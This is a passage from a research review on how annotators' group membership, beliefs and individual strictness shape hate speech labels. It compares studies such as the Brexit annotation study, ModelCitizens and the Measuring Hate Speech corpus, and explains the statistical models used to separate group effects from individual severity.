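Missed and amplified harm can be "roughly equal" for Muslims even if Muslims and non-Muslims disagreed about many posts, because the difference between the two errors is always the difference between the groups' overall rates of calling posts toxic. If each group calls 45 of 100 posts toxic, the two errors are equal, whichever posts each group chose. American Muslims and non-Muslims had about the same threshold, whereas the Muslim immigrants in the Brexit study had a much lower one than the control group.

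The result for women doesn't seem to reflect a general difference between the sexes. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports no significant difference between men's and women's offensiveness ratings. In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, women and men judged 400 assertions about women and rated the extreme cases consistently. However, Goyal and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men, the same direction as in ModelCitizens.

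### What added context changed

People on social media rarely see a statement alone, so Suvarna and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write two Reddit-style conversations around each one, one hostile and one neutral or constructive. In one of the harmless conversations, somebody asks whether it's true that all Asians love kung fu movies, and the reply is that kung fu movies are amazing. About 85% of the conversations passed a realism check by members of the targeted groups. Annotators rated each statement on its own before they saw it in a conversation.

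With context, disagreement between the two sides fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups, mostly because missed harm became more common. Amplified harm was still the more common error overall. Context tended to turn harmless labels into toxic ones for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and did the opposite for the other groups.

A hostile conversation could plausibly bring out a meaning that members of the group recognize and others don't. But Suvarna and colleagues report the hostile and harmless conversations together, so we can't tell from these figures which kind produced the extra missed harm. An average over the two is also a poor guide to real threads, where hostile and friendly replies don't come in equal numbers.

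### How much of the disagreement is chance

Two groups of three people will disagree on many posts even if they come from the same population. Suppose group membership had no effect, 40% of labels were "toxic", and annotators agreed at the average level in ModelCitizens, an alpha of about 0.36. Two random groups of three, each deciding by majority, would then disagree on roughly 20% to 30% of posts, depending on how many were borderline. The 27.5% disagreement rate is within that range, so it alone is weak evidence of a group difference.

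The imbalance between missed and amplified harm is better evidence, because chance should produce both about equally often. Suvarna and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between the ratings of targeted and non-targeted annotators, although these were weak for Latino and Mexican targets. But each annotator gave about 50 labels, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could still skew the result for one group.

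*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) directly compared groups of annotators with random groups, but it grouped annotators by country, not by whether they belonged to a targeted group. Five annotators from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled each of 1,580 posts. The majority labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average.

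Lee and colleagues then mixed the annotators from all five countries, drew random groups of five, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, so most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between any two small groups. Some pairs of countries still differed by much more than chance, especially Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74%. Goyal and colleagues could have run the same check by shuffling their annotators between the groups, and so could Suvarna and colleagues.

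### Annotators and targets in combination

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) covers many more groups. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 8,472 American crowdworkers labeled 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The annotators marked each post as hate, not hate or "maybe", and reported their own age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and political ideology.

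For each comparison, Giorgi and colleagues paired the label of an annotator who had a certain attribute with the label of one who didn't, on the same post. They then calculated two numbers:

intensity = (pairs where the group was stricter − pairs where it was more lenient) / all pairs that differed

prevalence = pairs that differed / all pairs

If 30 of 100 pairs differ and the group is stricter in 20 of those 30, prevalence is 0.30 and intensity is (20 − 10) / 30 ≈ 0.33. An intensity of 1 means the group is stricter in every disagreement, and −1 means it is always more lenient.

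In 29 comparisons, the annotators shared the attribute under attack, as when older annotators labeled posts about older people. Sixteen showed a significant difference at a fairly generous threshold of p < 0.1, after correction for the number of tests. The targeted group was stricter in ten of these and more lenient in six. Intensity was mostly within 0.25 of zero. The Brexit annotators would have an intensity of about 0.85, with a prevalence of about 0.18, judging by their labeling rates and the average kappa between the groups. The Brexit gap is therefore unusually lopsided, even compared with the significant differences.

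When Giorgi and colleagues paired every annotator attribute with every target attribute, 900 of 1,950 comparisons were significant. Some involved annotators from groups related to the target. Transgender women were much stricter than other annotators about posts attacking gay people, with an intensity of 0.92. Men were also stricter about those posts, at 0.74, although they were more lenient in general. Non-binary annotators tended to be lenient about attacks on straight people. Across many targets, teenagers and young adults were more lenient and older people were stricter. Dividing annotators only into target and control groups would miss these differences, and a control group of mostly retired people might label posts quite differently from one of mostly students.

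The exact figures need caution because a few heavily labeled posts can dominate a comparison. The average post had about 3.5 annotators, but the spread was so wide that a small number of posts must have had hundreds. A post with 300 annotators, 30 of them from the group, produces 8,100 pairs, while a post with three annotators, one of them from the group, produces two. The method also can't show whether a group is strict only about attacks on itself or about everything.

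### Why the direction differs from the Brexit result

The table gives the results in the same terms. The rows for Goyal and colleagues are only roughly comparable, because many of the comments they used were not about the raters' own group.

| Study | Targeted group | What annotators judged | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | Muslims and immigrants | Hate speech, by a written definition | Missed harm, by a wide margin |
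| Goyal and colleagues | African Americans | Toxicity in a discussion | Amplified harm in sharp disagreements, no significant difference on average |
| Goyal and colleagues | LGBTQ people | Toxicity in a discussion | Amplified harm in sharp disagreements, but control pool slightly more lenient on average |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people, women | Harm to the group | Amplified harm |
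| Suvarna and colleagues | Asian people | Harm to the group | Missed harm |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Latino people, Mexican people, Muslims | Harm to the group | Roughly equal |
| Giorgi and colleagues | 16 groups with significant differences | Hate speech | Missed harm for ten, amplified harm for six |

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause. None varied one feature while holding the others fixed, so the explanations below have at best indirect support.

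The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference at most. ModelCitizens asked non-Muslims how harmful a post was to Muslims, so they had to guess at other people's reactions and may have erred on the side of caution. The Brexit annotators instead applied a definition of hate speech to the tweet itself. Wording can reverse a small gap, since the African American pool was stricter on identity attacks but more lenient on insults. But Goyal's control raters also saw extra toxicity in the comments that divided the pools most, even though they weren't asked to guess at a group's reaction. In the Brexit data, the gap had the same direction for offensiveness as for hate speech.

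The posts themselves may matter as much. Akhtar and colleagues used real tweets from a bitter campaign about immigration, and their annotators knew what the campaign was about. ToxiGen's statements are machine-written and don't respond to any particular event. A non-Muslim reading one has little to go on except that it mentions Muslims, which could encourage over-labeling. When Suvarna and colleagues added conversations, missed harm rose, which is closer to the pattern in the Brexit tweets and suggests that context may matter. But amplified harm doesn't require machine-written text, since Goyal and colleagues found sharp disagreements of that kind over comments by real people.

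The evidence on country is stronger, but it comes from comparing countries, not targeted and non-targeted annotators. Lee and colleagues show that annotators in different countries label the same posts differently, and one of their examples looks like amplified harm. Australian and British majorities called a complaint about the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays hateful, while the majority in Singapore, where it was posted, did not. But the Singaporean majority's label doesn't show how Malays would label the post, and nobody in the study labeled as a member of the targeted group. No one has tested whether the differences between Muslim and non-Muslim annotators vary between Britain and the United States.

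Reclaimed language could explain amplified harm for some groups, because an outsider may mistake a friendly use of a reclaimed slur for an attack. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and gave them 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. They tended to want fewer reports of posts by members of their own group for the racial and homophobic slurs, but not for the slur against women.

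Annotators' assumptions about the author therefore change how they label a post. But Chance and colleagues had no control-group annotators, so we can't tell from their study whether outsiders make different assumptions about who is speaking. The explanation also fits ModelCitizens poorly, because ToxiGen specializes in implicit hate, which seldom depends on slurs, and amplified harm was common for posts about Jewish people too.

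*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) tested the related idea that outsiders misread dialect. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found tweets in African American English, although the researchers had expected them to. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) did find a difference, but in how annotators read emotion, which is not the same as judging whether a tweet is hateful. In tweets that used the dialect heavily, annotators from outside the group saw more disgust, while those inside it saw more of every other emotion.

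Suvarna and colleagues suggest that social norms may have made Americans especially alert to attacks on women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, so that outsiders overestimate the harm. This would also explain the result for Asian people if Americans are less alert to anti-Asian remarks. But they proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure anyone's sensitivity to norms, so it could fit almost any pattern across the eight groups. Separate ratings of how unacceptable people find prejudice against each group would test the idea.

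Annotation experience is a less discussed explanation, and it may be the most important one for Muslims. The control group's experience may have widened the Brexit gap, but both groups of annotators in ModelCitizens came from the same crowdworking platform. Goyal and colleagues cite a study in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to label content racist or sexist. A similar effect would fit the near-equal errors for American Muslims, although experienced linguistic annotators may not behave like experienced activists.

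### Few Muslim, migrant or refugee annotators

Very few comparisons like the Brexit study exist for Muslims, and even fewer for migrants or refugees. ModelCitizens is the most useful of the larger datasets on this point because it has 882 entries about Muslims with labels from Muslim annotators. But those annotators were American residents, of whom 37% were white, 26% Black and 15% Middle Eastern. Suvarna and colleagues don't report how many were immigrants.

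Despite its size, the corpus that Giorgi and colleagues used is of limited use for comparing targeted and non-targeted annotators. It has 12,509 labels for posts about Muslims but only 56 Muslim annotators. Each annotator labeled about 17 posts across all subjects, so if the posts were spread evenly, Muslims gave fewer than 100 of those labels. The corpus also has many posts attacking immigrants, undocumented people and migrant workers, but it doesn't record whether an annotator is a migrant, so researchers can't use it to compare migrants with other annotators.

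Datasets from other countries often include annotators from affected communities, but too few of them to compare. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers anti-immigrant comments on German TikTok, a subject close to the Brexit study's. Its six annotators all lived in Germany. Five were white and one was Asian, and two were non-native speakers of German whose first languages were Portuguese and Japanese. Even if both had migrated to Germany, two people with such different backgrounds could not represent the migrants those comments attack.

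*NaijaHate* (2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, has four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani. If the Fulani annotator labels tweets about Fulani people more strictly, we can't tell whether the difference is due to the group or the individual, because each group has only one annotator. All four also had to follow the same detailed definition, which would tend to suppress any difference.

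*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) describes a disagreement between annotators in Kenya over posts about the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups that were in power at the time. One annotator classed the group under attack as an ethnic minority and another as an indigenous group. After several discussions, they settled on a new category, "large ethnic groups". Anyone comparing targeted and non-targeted annotators there would first have to decide whether members of a group in power count as targeted.

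## Statistical models that separate group effects from individual strictness

A few unusually strict annotators can make their whole group look strict. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a small group in a large dataset may still have only a few dozen annotators. Researchers can estimate each annotator's strictness from all of that person's labels, then check whether group membership explains any differences in labels that individual strictness does not.

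A group's members may call more posts hateful whatever the subject, or only when a post attacks their own group. Researchers can tell these apart only if the same people label posts about several groups. The Brexit annotators looked only for hatred of immigrants and Muslims, so no model could show whether the three Muslim annotators were strict about hate speech in general or only about attacks on people like themselves.

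### The Rasch model behind the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) present the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which they designed for this kind of analysis. Giorgi and colleagues later used it for their pairwise comparisons. Kennedy and colleagues report that the corpus contains 50,070 comments and that its 11,143 crowdworkers answered ten questions about every comment they saw, such as whether it was disrespectful, dehumanized a group, or called for violence or mass killing. Only one question was directly about whether the comment was hate speech.

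Each worker rated 26 comments. Six came from a reference set that many others also rated, and the remaining 20 came from overlapping batches. The overlap is essential because someone who gives high ratings to 20 of 26 comments may be strict or may have received unusually vicious comments, and the only way to tell is to compare those ratings with other people's ratings of the same comments.

Kennedy and colleagues analyzed the ratings with item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model adds the strictness of the examiner. For hate speech, the comment takes the place of the pupil and the annotator takes the place of the examiner:

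log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that an annotator gives answer k to a question, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the answer one step lower, such as "agree" instead of "strongly agree". The other terms are:

- θ, the hatefulness of the comment
- δ, the difficulty of the question, which is higher for genocide than for insults because fewer comments go that far
- α, the severity of the annotator
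- τ_k, the difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below it

An annotator with a high α, the severity term, rates fewer posts as hateful, just as a severe examiner gives low marks. The term is easy to misread because "severity" can also suggest a readiness to call posts hateful, so it helps to think of α as reluctance to call them hateful.

### Two annotators rate one comment

In an invented example, Amina and Ben answer a yes-or-no question about one comment. The comment's hatefulness θ is 1, the question's difficulty δ is 0.5, and τ is 0. Amina's reluctance is −1 and Ben's is 1.

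For Amina, the log odds of "yes" are 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The odds are e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. For Ben, the log odds are 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, a probability of 38%. If they answer independently, they will disagree about 58% of the time, although neither is careless and the model contains no groups.

Amina and Ben disagree less often about extreme comments. If θ is 4, Amina says "yes" 99% of the time and Ben 92%. Individual strictness therefore causes the most disagreement on borderline comments, which are also where researchers look for group differences.

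Kennedy and colleagues conclude that agreement between annotators is a poor test of quality, because they would expect two people who differ greatly in strictness to give different answers. They care more about whether each person is consistent. Their estimates of annotators' strictness had a reliability of 94%, so the differences between annotators were mostly real and not estimation error.

The basic model assumes that an annotator is equally strict whatever the comment is about. If Amina is stricter about attacks on Muslims than about equally hateful attacks on others, this assumption is wrong, and researchers can measure how much her strictness differs.

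### Testing whether severity shifts with the target

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested this assumption on the same corpus, mainly with comments about Black and white people. They fitted the model separately to each set of comments, keeping the question difficulties fixed so that the results were on the same scale. For each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both sets, they subtracted the person's reluctance on comments about Black people from their reluctance on those about white people. This difference is the annotator's "lean", and a positive lean means that the annotator is stricter about attacks on Black people. General severity cancels out, so an annotator who is equally strict about both groups has a lean of zero.

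The median lean, measured as a difference in log odds, was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. These correspond to odds ratios of e^0.35 ≈ 1.42 and e^−0.03 ≈ 0.97. If a typical Black annotator had a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two ratings for a comment about white people, the chance would be about 59% for an equally hateful comment about Black people. For a typical white annotator, the chance would fall from 50% to about 49%.

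Using 55,603 ratings, Sachdeva and colleagues also added a term to the equation for each pairing of eight annotator races with eight target races. The table combines these results with the leans. "Stricter" means more likely to give a hateful rating, after the model accounts for the comment and the individual annotator.

| Annotators | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Comments about Black people, compared with white people | Odds ratio 1.42 |
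| White | Comments about Black people, compared with white people | Odds ratio 0.97 |
| White, Black | Comments about their own race | Stricter (p < 0.001) |
| Asian, Middle Eastern | Comments about their own race | Stricter (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Latinx | Comments about their own race | No significant shift |
| Native American, Pacific Islander, other | Comments about their own race | No significant shift, with small samples |
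| Non-religious, compared with Christian | Lean toward comments about Black people | Stronger (p ≈ 0.0002) |
| Liberal, compared with conservative | Lean toward comments about Black people | Stronger (p < 0.001) |

White annotators were also stricter about attacks on their own race, so the shift isn't limited to minorities. The religion result compares Christians with non-religious people on comments about race, so it doesn't show how Muslims and non-Muslims differ. The corpus also has too few Muslim annotators for a reliable separate estimate.

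Giorgi and colleagues' pairwise comparisons left open whether some groups are stricter about attacks on themselves than their general severity would predict. These results show that some are, at least for race. But individual leans varied widely, and annotators of both races leaned in both directions. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate term for each target, most of the terms did not differ significantly from zero. The average annotator had rated at most about six of the relevant comments, so the test can't show whether most people had no lean or one too small to detect.

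The estimates also depend on which group each comment targeted, which the annotators decided themselves and agreed on only moderately. If Black annotators recognize coded attacks that others don't count as being about Black people, the comparison may leave some of those ratings out. The hatefulness score θ comes from the same annotators' ratings, and most of those annotators were white, so it isn't a neutral standard.

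Adjusting for severity can also remove the difference a researcher wants to study. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) tested whether the wording associated with a high hate score depends on the annotator's race. They report that this interaction accounts for 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the text and the annotator's race. However, their outcome appears to be θ, which has one value per comment and already excludes annotator severity. If so, a Black and a white annotator who rated the same comment necessarily have the same score, and the 1.9% can only reflect which comments each person received.

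### Two clusters among ten similar annotators

The Rasch model places all comments on one line from supportive to genocidal. Annotators differ only in where they draw the boundary, apart from any shifts that researchers add. The conference paper *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. Its model allows annotators to disagree about which comments are worse, and estimates the number of separate scales from the data.

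Ten annotators each judged whether 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration were racist. The strictest labeled 1,575 comments racist and the most lenient labeled 379. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.389. In the model, an annotator's probability of labeling a comment racist is:

P(racist) = Φ(λθ − γ)

The cumulative normal curve Φ turns any number into a probability. The comment's position on the scale is θ, with an average of 0. The threshold γ is the annotator's reluctance, and λ measures how closely their labels follow the scale.

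The model sorted the annotators into a cluster of six and a cluster of four, each with its own scale of racism. The two scales correlated at 0.60, so the clusters agreed about most comments. The comments they disagreed about had more political vocabulary and expressed opinions about the news, whereas those that both clusters considered racist had more insults and stereotypes.

Each cluster includes both strict and lenient annotators. Thresholds ranged from −0.09 to 2.03 in the larger cluster and from −0.12 to 1.68 in the smaller one, and averaged about 0.8 in both. In the larger cluster, the annotator with the highest threshold would label an average comment "racist" about 2% of the time, while the annotator with the lowest would do so about 54% of the time.

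Cucco and colleagues report that the ten annotators had similar demographic characteristics, so the split probably has little to do with the usual demographic groups, though it could reflect politics or some other unrecorded trait. Methods that treat clusters in the labels as a sign of shared background, as Akhtar and colleagues hoped to do with the P-index, may therefore be misleading. The model also must assign each annotator to exactly one scale, and Cucco and colleagues don't report how much worse a single scale would fit. With only ten annotators, another sample might well have produced different clusters.

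### Disagreement that no grouping explains

Sachdeva and colleagues summarize each group's response to each target with one number, so differences between comments can cancel out. This would happen if Latinx annotators were stricter than others about some comments on Latinx people and more lenient about the rest. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that Latinx annotators vary in how they respond to such comments, but didn't test whether this explains the lack of a shift.

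Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure polarization inside each group separately for every comment and then average the results, so that opposite differences on different comments don't cancel out. Suppose three women rate one comment 1, 1 and 1 for toxicity, and three men rate it 5, 5 and 5. On another comment, the women all give 5 and the men all give 1. The sexes disagree as much as possible on both comments, but if a researcher pools the comments, each sex has three 1s and three 5s, and the difference disappears.

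Their polarization measure starts from a histogram of the ratings. It is 0 if the ratings have one peak, and rises toward 1 as they gather in separate peaks. For each comment in the example, the six ratings together have two peaks, but the ratings from each sex have only one, so sex fully explains the polarization.

Some polarization has no such explanation. If six people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5, any division into two groups leaves at least two of the three peaks together in one group. Real traits usually explain even less, because researchers can't regroup people for each new comment. Some polarization will therefore remain inside almost any group, even if the trait is relevant. To allow for this, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare each real group with random groups of the same size from the same annotators. Their score, called apunim, is:

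apunim = (polarization in the real group − polarization in random groups) / (1 − polarization in random groups)

### What a positive or negative score means

By this formula, a group's score is negative when its members agree with one another more than random annotators do, and positive when they are more divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos explain the signs the other way round, describing a group with a positive score as one that opposes the others and a group with a negative score as one divided within itself. The *Module Documentation* for apunim, the software that calculates the score, also describes a positive value as extra polarization due to group differences.

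The software's output confirms the formula. apunim's *Usage Examples* include two comments that group A rates low and group B rates high. Each group's ratings have a single peak, so its internal polarization is 0. The program gives scores of −1.35 for A and −1.78 for B. These scores match the formula if random groups have a polarization of about 0.58 and 0.64. A clear conflict between groups therefore produces negative scores. The scores also fall below the range of −1 to 1 that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos state, because the formula has no lower limit.

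The table shows scores for four datasets. The first row uses the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, and the second uses a large collection of social media comments rated for toxicity. The other two are the DICES datasets, which contain chatbot conversations rated for racism. All scores shown are statistically significant.

| Dataset | More agreement inside the group than in random groups | Less agreement inside the group than in random groups |
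|---|---|---|
| *Annotators with Attitudes* | Black (−0.30), women (−0.18) | White (0.14), men (0.09) |
| Toxicity comments | White (−0.04), women (−0.03), religion not important (−0.08) | Men (0.03), religion very important (0.05) |
| DICES-350 | African American (−0.04) | Asian (0.07) |
| DICES-990 | Latino (−0.13), white (−0.12), women (−0.02) | African American (0.09), men (0.03) |

Correcting the sign reverses several published interpretations. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that very religious annotators agree with each other and oppose everyone else, but their figures suggest that these annotators were slightly more divided than random groups, and that people for whom religion was not important were more united. In the three datasets with significant results for gender, women were more united than random groups and men were less united.

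They also call race the most consistent driver of polarization, but only its statistical significance is consistent. Black annotators were more united than random groups in two datasets and more divided in a third. White annotators' scores also went in both directions. Most scores are close to zero, and none shows which group was stricter. A group can be united because it opposes the others or because its members reach the majority's view more reliably.

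To find out how many annotators the method needs, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew smaller samples from the people who had rated each comment and checked how much the polarization estimate varied. The estimate became fairly stable at about 20 annotators per comment. The DICES datasets have at least 70, but the other two datasets have only five or six, so a group may have two or three people rating a given comment. Averaging over thousands of comments makes the overall score more stable, but estimates for individual comments stay unreliable.

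### Predicting one annotator's labels

Even a real group difference may be of little use for predicting how one member will label a comment. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much group membership adds to a model that already learns from each person's labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. The basic model used one shared language model to read the comments and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels.

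They then added a layer for each gender, age, education or sexuality group, testing one trait at a time. An extra layer can improve a model just by making it bigger, so they also trained versions with people shuffled randomly among the groups. The table shows the results for gender. The F1 score measures how well the model predicts both toxic and non-toxic labels, out of 100.

| Annotators | No group layer | Real gender groups | Shuffled groups |
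|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

The real groups did not significantly improve predictions for any of the four traits. But the model already had about 22 labels from each person, and it may have learned from them anything that group membership would have added. The comments also covered many subjects, and the traits did not include race or religion. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the comments are about the annotators' own groups.

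Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a harder test, with annotators who were not in the model's training data. They combined five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 2,614 annotators in all. They trained one version of the language model Llama 3 on the text alone and another on the text plus the annotator's race, age, gender and education. Other versions used an identification number for each annotator, with or without the demographic details.

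When predicting how familiar annotators would label new texts, demographics helped, but the annotator's identification number helped much more, and using both was no better than using the number alone. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably. The demographic gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as a number would, and the model can learn how she labels without learning anything about Hispanic women as a group.

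Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their model combined six or more traits, including political ideology, and had an F1 score of 0.73 (out of 1) on part of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, compared with 0.61 for a model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They argue that the 2023 study found no benefit because such layers need more than about 20 labels per person.

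That criticism is reasonable, but Zhang and Çöltekin's own results don't show that demographics predict the labels of annotators the model hasn't seen. They separated the training and test comments but not the annotators. By the totals they report, at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test also appeared in the training data, and a combination of six traits could identify many of them. They also didn't try a model trained on individual labels using only the text, so part of the gain may come from dropping the separate layers.

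### How a real gap can leave prediction weak

Suppose 1,000 target-group annotators and 1,000 control annotators label the same post, and 60% of the target group and 50% of the control group call it hateful. The gap of ten percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

Suppose someone has to guess one annotator's label. Without knowing the person's group, the best guess is "hateful", which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the group leaves the average accuracy at 55%, because the best guess for a target-group annotator is still "hateful", and either guess about a control annotator is right half the time.

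Individual strictness can be much more informative than group membership. Suppose half of each group is strict and half is lenient. In the target group, 90% of strict people and 30% of lenient people call the post hateful. In the control group, the figures are 80% and 20%. The group averages are still 60% and 50%, but knowing whether a person is strict or lenient makes guesses about their label much more accurate.

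| What the guesser knows | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| The post | 55% |
| The post and the annotator's group | 55% |
| The post and whether the annotator is strict | 80% |
| All three | 80% |

This is the pattern that the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues found with familiar annotators, where knowing the individual made the group redundant.

The same gap can still change a gold label. If three randomly chosen target-group annotators vote on the post, the majority will say "hateful" about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for three control annotators. With 101 annotators from each group, the figures are about 98% and 50%. Voting averages out the individual differences that make prediction hard, so a gap too small to predict one person's label can largely determine the result of a large vote. Dataset makers therefore have reason to consider who their annotators are, even when group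 membership is a weak predictor of individual labels.

Accuracy over a whole dataset can also hide the posts where membership matters. In the Brexit study, the target group labeled 20.5% of tweets hateful and the control group about 5.3%. Based on these rates alone, the best guess for every label is "not hateful", which is right about 87% of the time. Knowing the annotator's group would not change this guess. But membership predicts every label on the 62 tweets that completely split the groups.

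The missing test is whether group membership predicts how new annotators label posts about their own group. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest using the Brexit data for small experiments of this kind, and judging by the pairwise kappas, membership would probably help there. But the data include only three Muslim annotators, so even if a model predicted each one's labels from the other two's, it would be tested on only three people.

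## Beliefs, lived experience and differences within targeted groups

Group membership can affect labels only through what annotators believe, remember or notice as they read. One or more of these must explain why the three Muslim immigrants in the Brexit study called about four times as many tweets hateful as the control group did. Researchers who measure beliefs and experiences directly often find that these predict labels better than membership does. But some of their questions call for nearly the same judgment as the labeling itself.

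### Racist beliefs and views on free speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 American crowdworkers rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts, including a question about why there is no white history month, expressed prejudice against Black people without slurs or swearing. The crowdworkers then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. The questionnaire on racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

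The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes, as well as politics and race, correlated with ratings of the five anti-Black posts. Correlations range from −1 to 1.

| Annotator | Rated posts as offensive | Rated posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Supports freedom of offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |
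| Is empathetic | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Is Black rather than white | about 0.10 | not significant |

On average, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59. This difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 between race and rating, or 0.15 if the sample had included equal numbers of Black and white people. Based on the squared correlations, about 26% of the variation in ratings is associated with racist beliefs and 1% or 2% with race.

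The small race gap could come entirely from differences in beliefs if Black participants scored 0.6 standard deviations lower than white participants on the racist-beliefs questionnaire. But the study measured beliefs and ratings in one sitting, so it can't show which influenced the other.

Another explanation for the high correlations is that the questionnaire asks about opinions much like those in the posts. A person who thinks white people are the ones treated unfairly will probably agree with the post about white history month, and people seldom find their own opinions racist. The correlations therefore partly reflect people being consistent between the questionnaire and their ratings.

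In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts and answered one question per attitude instead of a full questionnaire. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, while annotators' race and politics were not significantly associated with those ratings.

Whether beliefs made annotators stricter or more lenient depended on the kind of post. Conservatives in the second study rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did, especially when a post contained a reclaimed slur. An annotator can therefore be lenient about attacks on Black people but strict about the way some Black people write. A single severity score per annotator would average these tendencies together.

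Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite an experiment in which reactions to hate speech also depended on its target. People with more prejudice against Black people tended to defend hate speech against them as free speech. People with little prejudice thought free speech protected an attack on Black people less than an attack on white people.

### Stereotypes about the group in the post

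Annotators may also judge an attack by what they think of its target. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. They asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants, Jews and women. They combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness into a "warmth" score and used a single rating of intelligence as "competence". The participants then labeled 56 posts that trained annotators had disagreed about, seven about each group.

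People who thought a group was more competent labeled slightly more posts about it as hateful. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels. At that rate, if people who gave the lowest rating labeled three of the seven posts hateful on average, those who gave the highest would label about 3.7. How warm people thought the group was made no significant difference.

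That effect is far too small to explain the Brexit gap. If Muslims rated Muslims two points higher for intelligence than outsiders did, they would give about 6% more hate labels, not four times as many. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also don't compare members of the eight groups with other people, so their study can't show how much of any difference between members and non-members comes from stereotypes.

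They also report that people disagreed less with other annotators about groups they considered competent. But their printed formula for disagreement counts the people who gave the same label. This is probably a slip, but if they used the formula as printed, the result means the opposite.

In a much larger set of posts labeled by trained research assistants, the pattern reversed, with posts about supposedly competent groups getting fewer hate labels. The researchers suggest that training made these annotators more alert to attacks on marginalized groups. But here they measured competence by how closely a group's name was associated with words like "capable" in Wikipedia text, not by what the annotators thought. The larger set also had many more posts about some groups than others. The reversal may therefore have nothing to do with training.

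### People who have been harassed

The most direct account of a target-group annotator's expertise is that they have been a target of hate speech themselves. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 Americans, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants also said whether they had ever witnessed toxic content online (77% had) or been its target (29% had).

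The table shows how each trait changes the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Religion very important, compared with not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target | 1.48 |
| Parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 |

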